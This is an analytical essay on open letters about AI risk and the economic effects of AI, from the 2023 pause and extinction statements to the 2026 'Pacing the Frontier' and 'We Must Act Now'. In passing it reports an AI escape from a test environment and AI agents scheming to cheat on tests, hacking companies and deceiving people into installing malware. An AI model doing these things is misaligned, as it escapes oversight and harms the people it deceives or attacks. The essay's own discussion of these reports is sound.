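Politicians most often object that a pause would help rivals, above all China. In 2023 the institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That was a reasonable defence of a short pause by the leaders, but it does not work for a prohibition with no end date. Later campaigns instead propose an international agreement. Fortune reported that some experts want something like nuclear arms control, with each side verifying the other's restraint. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's British campaign, admitted to Ahmed that global regulation would be difficult but said it must urgently be the goal.

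ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that some of the industry also opposed a coordinated slowdown. Within two days of Amodei's appeal, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the US president's view that whoever wins with AI wins. The institute had answered this argument in 2023, writing that nobody wins by launching potentially uncontrollable systems. The two positions rest on different guesses about whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. Trump's reasoning would have force if it could, because falling behind would then be a serious danger, but if nobody could control superintelligence, the country that finished first would just lose control before the others did.

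## Letters that name the danger and ask for readiness, not a halt

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously doubt that a halt would work, or think it is too early for one, and so won't sign a letter that calls for it. Some organisers have therefore named the danger without proposing a remedy, or have asked governments only to prepare one.

The best argument for asking less is that people who disagree about what to do can still sign a narrow enough text, and their signatures show one another that they share a fear. A scientist at an AI company may fear a catastrophe and assume that colleagues would find the fear silly, while the colleagues assume the same about the scientist. A public list of names corrects all of them at once, and each also learns that the others have seen it. This matters in a race because a company will hold back only if it expects its rivals to do so too.

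Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley and Meta, calls deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world may never need, but thinks nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. If the danger turns out to be small, governments will have wasted some money and diplomatic effort on preparations. A halt is much harder to justify when the danger is only a possibility, because it would cause losses from the first day.

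The drawback is that people can sign a narrow text and then carry on exactly as before.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. In it, the signers call for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, on a par with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

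The sentence gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one per cent can sign it as easily as someone who puts it at fifty. "Mitigating" covers any measure that lowers the risk, from safety research to a worldwide ban. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is the boldest part, because governments already spend heavily on both and have treaties and agencies for them. But the signers did not ask for a treaty or an agency for AI, or say whose priority it should be, so nobody can check whether the statement has succeeded.

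DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the statement's preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself. In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns.

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because it would draw broader agreement than a letter. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, thought that a longer text could bury the core message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). He told the New York Times that he had not wanted a menu of thirty possible interventions. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the signers did not necessarily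 agree on what the threat might look like, let alone on how to stop it.

The short text drew signatures from people who had not signed the pause letter. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had complained that the earlier letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president of Anthropic. Meyer remarked that 22 words hardly offered more nuance but did get rid of "that contentious pause business". Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the month before, also signed. He had avoided criticising any company while he worked there.

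Musk and Wozniak, the best-known names on the pause letter, did not sign the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no one from Meta signed either. The center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. Its newsletter reported signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia.

Altman's case suggests that some company heads had objected to the pause letter's remedy rather than its account of the danger. Meyer's less flattering explanation was that a warning without details makes the technology sound powerful and leaves the companies free to do as they like. Both explanations can be true. Anyone who later wants to regulate the executives can quote the sentence back at them, but signing it did not require them to change their plans.

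Hendrycks hoped the statement would make people think about policies that could reduce the risk. Within about a week, the center backed two proposals from an open letter by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The proposals were that developers should be legally liable for harm their systems cause and that people should be able to override a system's decisions. The center had kept both proposals out of the statement so that people could agree about the danger without first agreeing about liability law.

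### Red lines for governments to draw

On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a more demanding text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), at the United Nations General Assembly. It came from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The *Global Call* urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning specific prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It also urges them to make sure that the red lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

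In this call, the signers ask governments to set prohibitions by a deadline but leave open what to prohibit. The organisers say they endorse no specific red line and that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions. Some of their examples concern how people use AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons or using it to deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human. Others concern what a system can do, and would bar developers from building AI that copies or significantly improves itself without authorisation, or that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

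Governments can enforce a ban on a use much as they enforce other laws, by punishing whoever breaks it. A ban on a capability has the same weakness as the definition in Sobel's bill, because developers may discover the capability only after building the system.

HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's director, as saying that nations that cannot agree on what they want from AI must at least agree on "what AI must never do". Prohibitions are a sensible place to start, since even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. But agreement alone achieves little. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, and some of them still use it that way.

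The organisers left out the word "extinction" because they believed it would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about the difficulty of keeping "meaningful human control", which people would have to lose first in most extinction scenarios. More than 200 prominent people had signed at launch, and over 300 have now signed, along with more than 90 organisations. The signatories include the former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai also signed, as did PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

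The deadline is the weakest part. The signers ask for enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but under the organisers' own list of next steps, governments would only begin negotiating by then, through a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers. Starting negotiations by then is more realistic, but a much smaller request.

The treaties the organisers cite as precedents also show how much depends on enforcement. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing it.

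Governments are not going to meet the deadline. On 23 November 2026, the UN secretary-general was still asking them to develop a framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). There is some movement. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). That same week, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country wanted no part in any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies.

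### Employees write to their employers

People outside AI companies can't prepare for dangers that insiders aren't allowed to tell them about. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", and some of them also feared retaliation.

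The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help, because these laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. For example, a company that cut its safety tests short to meet a launch date might have broken no law. The Hill reported that the signers asked companies to commit to several principles. One was to make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, which is easy to check by reading its contracts. Another was to support "a culture of open criticism".

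In early 2026, employees wrote to their employers again. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company had refused to drop those limits. According to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their companies to keep to the same limits.

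### "Pacing the Frontier", step by step

The employees who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 wrote to the US government instead, and two of their employers backed them. The escape from OpenAI's test environment had alarmed the industry days earlier. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement is about 155 words long, and nearly every clause advances its argument.

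The signers begin with the automation of AI research. They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close" to it, and that there is "a real risk" that AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it. In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do more and more of the work of designing and training their successors, and each generation may take less time to build the next.

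The signers had seen the beginnings of it at work. Nolan notes that Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in a comment saved by akrolsmir that the models also help design and analyse experiments, and that this has significantly sped up progress. He added that he was not sure "if or where it tops out". It could top out fairly soon if, say, research is limited more by chips than by ideas. That would not contradict the signers, who claimed only that the risk is real.

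They conclude from the risk that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging dangers, improve security and strengthen oversight. They do not ask anyone to use that option now.

The signers then make an argument about competition that supporters of a halt also make, and they apply it to countries as well as companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a criticism from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Any one company could stop, but its rivals would carry on and frontier AI would keep advancing.

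Antitrust law may be one reason the companies don't agree among themselves to slow down. Two signers, Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google, mentioned it in their comments. Competitors who jointly hold back their products may be breaking the law, but a government could permit it. The statement does not mention antitrust law, although it is one of the best reasons for involving a government.

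The signers next claim that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They do not list these tools, and one signer, Lauren Deason of Meta, commented that "much more clarity will be needed" on what pacing the frontier means. One possible tool is a way for inspectors to check what a data centre's chips are doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong, has found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if its operator reports enough information about them. An inspector could in principle rerun a sample of the reported work and check whether the numbers match.

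The governance tools would include an authority with the staff and legal power to carry out such inspections. Tim Fist, who works on AI policy, suggested starting with government expertise, transparency, monitoring and better enforcement of chip export controls. Song insisted that any system be international and based on measured risk, because arbitrary thresholds could stifle innovation and still miss real dangers.

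Finally, the signers ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools. This request is modest because the government need not lead the effort, the tools are for pacing only automated AI development, and a sceptical official could claim to have met the request by funding a few workshops.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. That would be a strong objection to a request for American companies to slow down, but the signers asked for an international effort because they share his worry. They can't show that China would take part, or that the Trump administration would want it to.

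The argument also assumes that having the option does no harm, and some signers were uneasy about this. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown "concentrate power", and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who called his endorsement conflicted, was deeply wary of how any government might use technology this powerful. Inspectors who can see what every large data centre is doing would also be useful to a government with other aims. Drago answered that people who design a mechanism early have a better chance of building in protections than people who invent one in an emergency. That seems right, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

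### Who signed and who endorsed it

The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,224 a day later, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. Nearly half of the early signatures came from Anthropic staff.

Many signers were senior. Anthropic's included Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's included Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's included the chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and the head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was the only conspicuous absence. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

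Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The signers had asked nothing of the companies, so neither had to promise anything about its own conduct.

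The comments confirm that a narrow text can unite people who want very different things. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good if done without proper care, and preferred a well-researched plan to a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". All three agreed that somebody should work out how to carry out a pause, though they probably would not have agreed on the pause itself.

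### Is the wording too soft?

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause and concluded that it understates the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) printed the critique with his replies in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They agree about the danger, so their dispute is almost entirely about how to write an open letter.

Soares objected first to the opening, where the signers say that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". By his account, some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others above 90. He argued that engineers so divided over whether a bridge would collapse would close it, and would look ridiculous if they said it could greatly improve commuting but that this was not guaranteed. Mowshowitz agreed that the "not guaranteed" sentence was the softest and wished it were stronger.

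Soares objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which he called "mealy-mouthed". He suspected that ordinary readers would think of the problems companies have now, such as models that break out of test environments, while many signers meant future machines that could escape for good and replace humanity. He also thought that "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence, and that mentioning them made the problem sound like one that normal methods can solve.

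Mowshowitz replied that the text was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and that this was correct. He argued that people could support preparation without endorsing any particular view of the risk, and that security and oversight would help somewhat even if they were not enough. Soares considered "pace" a weasel word, but Mowshowitz defended it because it separates the request from earlier calls to pause or shut down. Soares wanted the signers to say that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that version, but thought far fewer people would have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it.

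He is probably right that the word "stop" would have put signatories off, given how many company leaders avoided the pause letter. Soares has the stronger argument about naming the danger. Amodei, Dragan, Song, Schulman and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba all signed "Pacing the Frontier", and all had signed a 2023 statement that used the word "extinction". Plainer language would not obviously have driven them away, although it might have deterred some of the other thousand signatories, or the officials in Washington whom they hoped to persuade.

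The ambiguity could also cause trouble later, because an official who takes "emerging risks" to mean hacking may pay for better defences against hackers and consider the matter closed. The signers' comments are some protection against this, since they appear on the same website and many are much blunter than the statement itself. Leo Gao's comment that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" is one of the most widely quoted lines from the episode. Far fewer of his colleagues would have signed alongside him without the softer statement.

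Soares himself was glad that the statement existed and called it progress, while insisting that the field must do better.

### State legislators turn to the companies

Five weeks later, five American state legislators asked the companies to do the pacing themselves. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), dated 3 September 2026, called on all frontier AI laboratories to "immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which they would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify independently.

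The signers were the lead sponsors of three state frontier AI safety laws: Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes for New York's RAISE Act, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen for Illinois's SB 315, and Scott Wiener for California's SB 53. Wiener had also signed the red lines call. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI had proposed in June that Congress write these three laws into a federal framework and then stop states from making their own.

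The lawmakers asked companies for a voluntary agreement because, they said, AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They said they did not regard the agreement as a replacement for state, federal or international measures. They also cited reports of AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

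Bores and colleagues went further than the employees by asking for an actual agreement, not just the means of making one. They wanted the laboratories to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race to build more capable systems. That condition is nearly as hard to apply as those in the 2025 superintelligence statement, because there is no common unit for measuring safety and capability.

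The legislators also asked for immediate independent verification, whereas the July signers had said that the tools for pacing the whole frontier did not exist. An agreement among a handful of American companies would need fewer such tools than a worldwide one, because the companies could let auditors into their offices. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had already said in July that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved. The laboratories would still have to deal with antitrust law, which the legislators did not mention.

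## Economists' letters on preparing for disruption

AI could disrupt work and wages even if people never lose control of it. Economic letters mainly concern AI's effect on jobs, incomes, ownership or the distribution of wealth. Their signers usually assume that AI development will continue, and they want governments, companies and researchers to prepare for the results.

The best argument for writing such a letter now is that institutions take years to build. To insure people against losing their jobs to AI, a government has to find out which jobs are going, pass a law and hire staff to run the scheme. Silicon Canals adds that schools are slow to revise what they teach and unions need time to negotiate. If AI transforms the economy within five years, a government that starts when unemployment rises will finish long after many people have spent their savings. Anton Korinek, an economist at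 the University of Virginia, made this argument when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released "We Must Act Now" in July 2026. He said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", and that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, whereas steam, electricity and computers each gave them decades.

Some preparations would be useful even if AI turned out to be a disappointment, so the argument for preparing does not depend on a confident forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive of the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The study found that the programme shortened unemployment by nearly four months on average, raised participants' total earnings by over $18,000 and paid for itself. A similar programme for people who lose their jobs to software could help in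 a small disruption as well as a large one.

The obvious reason for doubt is that well-informed people have given this warning before and been wrong.

### "The Triple Revolution" (1964)

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum with 26 names on the covering letter. Only a few of the signatories were economists, including Gunnar Myrdal of Sweden, who later won a Nobel prize. The others included the chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes; Michael Harrington, who wrote a famous book on American poverty; Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*; and the student activists Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin.

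The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum is about cybernation, which the signers argued could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. But most people could buy goods only if they had a job. Those who lost their jobs would stop buying, they argued, which would put other people out of work while factories stood partly idle. The signers therefore saw the economic problem as how to distribute abundance. The committee proposed giving every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", in place of unemployment insurance and other welfare payments. For the transition, the signers also proposed large programmes of public works, cheap housing and public transport.

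The signers wanted a planned expansion of cybernation. They mentioned that some authorities instead wanted to slow technological change so that industry could adapt.

They also wrote that raising demand fast enough to employ everyone had proved impossible and would get harder each year. They expected more and more people to give up looking for work. They foresaw "no significant job creation" in the private sector in the coming years if cybernation spread to services, as many authorities anticipated.

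These predictions failed. American unemployment, which the signers put at 5.5 per cent or more, was below 4 per cent by 1966, and the country now has more than twice the 69 million jobs it had when they wrote. The labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) rose as more women took paid work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, it was last below 60 per cent in the 1960s and stood at 62.6 per cent in 2025. The signers' error is partly excused by their warning that military and space spending was propping up employment, since the Vietnam War soon increased military spending. But employment kept growing for decades after the war ended.

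The White House replied on 6 April that officials would give the memorandum "thoughtful consideration", and pointed to a planned commission on technological change. Johnson (1964) had already proposed that commission to Congress in *Letter to the President of the Senate* on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the committee's letter, so the committee can't take credit for it. The signers had also described such measures as "bound to fall short".

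### The 2015 letter on the digital economy

In June 2015 Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), signed an "Open Letter on the Digital Economy" with other economists, technologists and investors. They were much more optimistic than the 1964 committee. They welcomed digital technology but worried that most American households had seen little income growth. They proposed better policy on education, infrastructure, trade, immigration and research, new ways for businesses to share their gains, and more study of the digital economy.

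The signers did not forecast mass unemployment, so its absence does not count against them. McAfee (2026) points out in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that real median income in the United States has continued to rise in the AI era, so their worry about incomes looks somewhat dated. Eleven years after they asked for research, and after many papers, Brynjolfsson was still warning that economists were "flying blind".

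### "We Must Act Now", sentence by sentence

Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford, organised "We Must Act Now" with fellow economists Korinek, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Korinek is on leave from his university to lead work on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic, a frontier AI company, according to UVA Darden (2026).

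The text has 88 words in four sentences. The signers write in the first sentence that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They hedge with "may" and do not define "radically". McAfee, who refused to sign, did not object to this sentence and would have worded it more strongly.

In the second sentence, the signers write that more powerful AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and over "a vastly shorter time frame". The speed makes the matter urgent, because a change of the same size spread over a century would leave plenty of time to adapt. McAfee thought the claim about speed was too strong and did not expect an unprecedented transformation by 2030. However, the signers name no year, and their ten years refer to the power of AI, so the economic effects could come later.

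The third sentence pairs a risk, "large-scale job displacement", with an opportunity, "major gains in living standards". Displacement need not cause lasting unemployment. If AI displaces a million bookkeepers and they all find other jobs, unemployment returns to its earlier level. The signers can therefore include economists who think AI will leave the total number of jobs unchanged.

In the last sentence, the signers ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to work out how transformative AI would affect the economy. They also want "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI so that it "complements humans and benefits society". They do not say which group should do what. Economists can do the research, and many of the signers could start immediately. Technology leaders decide which products to build and have detailed records of how people use them. Only policymakers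 can change taxes or unemployment insurance.

In economics, a machine "complements" workers if it makes their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them if it means employers need fewer of them. The same program can do either. Software that drafts legal documents might let a paralegal handle more difficult cases, or let the firm manage without a paralegal.

### Who signed

More than 200 people had signed the statement when it came out on 13 July. Later that week the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The Stanford lab counted sixteen Nobel laureates at launch. Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), published early on 13 July, counted fifteen. A late signature could explain the difference.

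The signatories held a wide range of political views. Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, who favour a large role for government, signed alongside Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, who generally trust markets, and the conservative historian Niall Ferguson. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who disagree sharply about whether AI threatens human survival. The most informative signatories may be Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024 and had long played down predictions of mass job losses.

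Company staff also signed, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*), OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar, Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They all signed as individuals. Silicon Canals points out that their signatures do not oblige the companies to publish data on jobs, delay a product or pay for retraining.

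### What the statement leaves out

The statement proposes no policy, sets no deadline and does not make any particular body responsible. It also does not estimate how many jobs AI will displace or give ministers any guidance on what to do first.

The organisers could have been more specific, because others already had been. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* mentions the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, who wants to overhaul unemployment insurance and pay for displaced workers to move. It also mentions Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, whose ideas include wage insurance and incentives for employers to hire young people. Either proposal would probably have cost the organisers some of their free-market signatories. (Trade unions and creative workers have written their own appeals, with more specific demands.)

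The committee of 1964, by contrast, asked for a guaranteed income and made numerical predictions, which readers could see within a few years were wrong. The signers of 2026 have protected themselves from this by writing "may" and "could". Their caution is honest, given how little anyone knows, but it also means that almost nothing that happens in the next decade could prove them wrong.

### What the signers disagree about

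The signers' separate comments show how wide a range of views the wording covers. Acemoglu wants to change what companies build. He wrote that the current pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do, is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Some of his fellow signers are employed to develop such AI. Agrawal commented on political and economic systems, which he thinks will determine whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that better data was one of his highest priorities. Bengio, quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), wanted "collective, democratic choices" rather than leaving the outcome to market forces.

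The economists also disagree widely about how large the effects will be. Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that realistic near-term use of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also cite a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. The two describe different situations, since Korinek assumed machines that could do almost all human work and Acemoglu did not. To prepare, a government would need retraining schemes in Acemoglu's scenario and a new way to provide most citizens with an income in Korinek's.

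Acemoglu has become more worried since then. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI had improved surprisingly fast around the turn of the year and could definitely do 10 per cent of jobs within ten years. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would do 40 or 50 per cent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a forecast he attributed to Dario Amodei. The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz signed the statement, though he found it "too weak" because it "doesn't establish any principle that the government should seek".

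### Does it speak for the profession?

Karger and colleagues provide a better check on economists' views than an open letter does, because they asked for numerical estimates and a letter's famous signatories are not a sample of the profession. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the economists $100 an hour.

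The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave the probability of each scenario and then forecast the American economy, both overall and assuming a given scenario came true. This let the researchers separate respondents' beliefs about AI from their beliefs about its effect on the economy.

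| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Annual growth expected in 2045–49 | The same, if progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The first sentence of "We Must Act Now" therefore has solid support, since the average economist thought it more likely than not that AI would advance a great deal in only four or five years. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution has much less. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, and even then the median forecast was growth of 3.5 per cent a year, which the United States managed in the 1990s. (Growth rates are an imperfect test of that comparison. The British economy grew more slowly during the Industrial Revolution than the American one does now, and the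 effects were huge because growth continued for generations.)

The economists were gloomier about work. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected labour force participation to fall to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or about 10 million lost jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939. Losing 10 million jobs over 25 years would be large-scale displacement by most standards, though gradual enough for governments to respond.

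They were also very unsure, which makes it reasonable for economists to sign a statement that says "could". Their typical range for annual growth after rapid progress ran from 1 to 7 per cent. At 1 per cent the economy would take about seventy years to double, and at 7 per cent about ten.

The survey is limited evidence about economists in general. Most of the 69 work on AI or on growth and technology, and only two came from the researchers' pool of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Younger economists and Europeans were also more willing to take part, which the researchers adjusted for. The larger problem is that the survey closed five months before the statement came out. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the same people would probably give a figure higher than 14 per cent now.

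Karger and colleagues found that economists' disagreement about AI's effects was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts Cunningham, an organiser of the statement, who had argued in 2025 that the disagreement came mainly from differing views of how fast AI will improve. If Karger and colleagues are right, economists will not settle the argument just by waiting to see how good the models get, which supports the case for the research the signers want.

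About 72 per cent of the economists supported retraining for workers whose jobs AI threatens, but only 37 per cent supported a universal basic income and 14 per cent a job guarantee. Among the public, 57 per cent wanted a job guarantee. The researchers did not ask whether governments should steer AI towards complementing workers, so the survey can't show what economists think of the most disputed word in the statement.

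### Too vague to sign?

Critics attacked the statement for demanding too little and for demanding too much, and the economics writer Noah Smith made both criticisms. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (Smith, 2026), he worried that the organisers might publish a second statement with policies in it, and that people would assume everyone who had signed the first one agreed. If he had signed, he would then have approved "unknown policy proposals".

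Smith also thought the call to steer AI, the main idea of a book by Acemoglu and Johnson, was a clue to those proposals. Acemoglu has said that he "had a hand in revising" the text and could not have signed the first version. He did not say which words he changed, but Smith's guess that they included the part about steering is plausible. The signers can answer that anyone who dislikes a second statement is free to say so, as Kurz did about the first. It is also hard to imagine a list of policies that both Krugman and Cowen would have signed.

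The political scientist Dave Karpf was harsher in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*. He argued that the AI industry needs a steady supply of stories about an imminent revolution, and that a bland text with an alarming title and sixteen laureates provided one. He called the text "a request for research funding". He is right that the companies benefit from such headlines and economists from research grants, but people with an interest in a claim can still be right about it. Acemoglu, who has called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", also has no obvious reason to help with the industry's publicity.

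### Can anyone steer a technology?

Most of the economists who objected on principle objected to steering. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought it absurd for policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". Henderson accepted the statement's first two points but thought "steer" sounded "an awful lot like government control".

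Smith made the argument most carefully. He wrote that inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions, and that they know least about the most general ones. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power, so he could not have known whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but hospitals then hired more of them at higher pay. Smith thought a panel of experts that rewarded some kinds of AI and punished others would be acting more or less at random.

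This is a strong objection to picking inventions in advance, but a weaker one to changing the incentives that all businesses face. Karger and colleagues describe work by Abbott and Bogenschneider, who point out that tax systems tax labour while letting companies deduct the cost of machines that replace it. A company may then automate a job that a person could do more cheaply before tax. A government could remove that bias without predicting anything about AI, and doing so would steer businesses somewhat towards human workers. Cochrane himself has accepted an example of successful public incentives. On a podcast from the libertarian Cato Institute, he and Bourne discussed governments' advance orders for mRNA vaccines, which Cochrane called "a great one", though he thought such cases were rare.

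### Should governments wait?

Some critics want governments to do nothing for now. In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organisation, Basharzad (2026) argued that the predicted changes should already be visible in productivity and employment figures, and are not. He asked what market failure required immediate regulation, and warned that rules based on what might happen would stifle innovation and protect established firms. Cochrane agreed that governments should react to problems "if and when they occur". He compared AI with aviation, where people fixed safety problems as they met them.

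A good deal of evidence supports them. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, reported in June 2026 that measures of AI use showed "no connection to changes in employment or unemployment", according to Platformer. Of 16 leading economists in a Wall Street Journal survey that month, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

The best evidence of harm so far concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP track 4.6 million workers, and Lichtenberg reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year. It isn't certain that AI is the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose study Karger and colleagues summarise, found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether employers had adopted AI. Economists also disagree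 about which jobs are exposed. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differ most for the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

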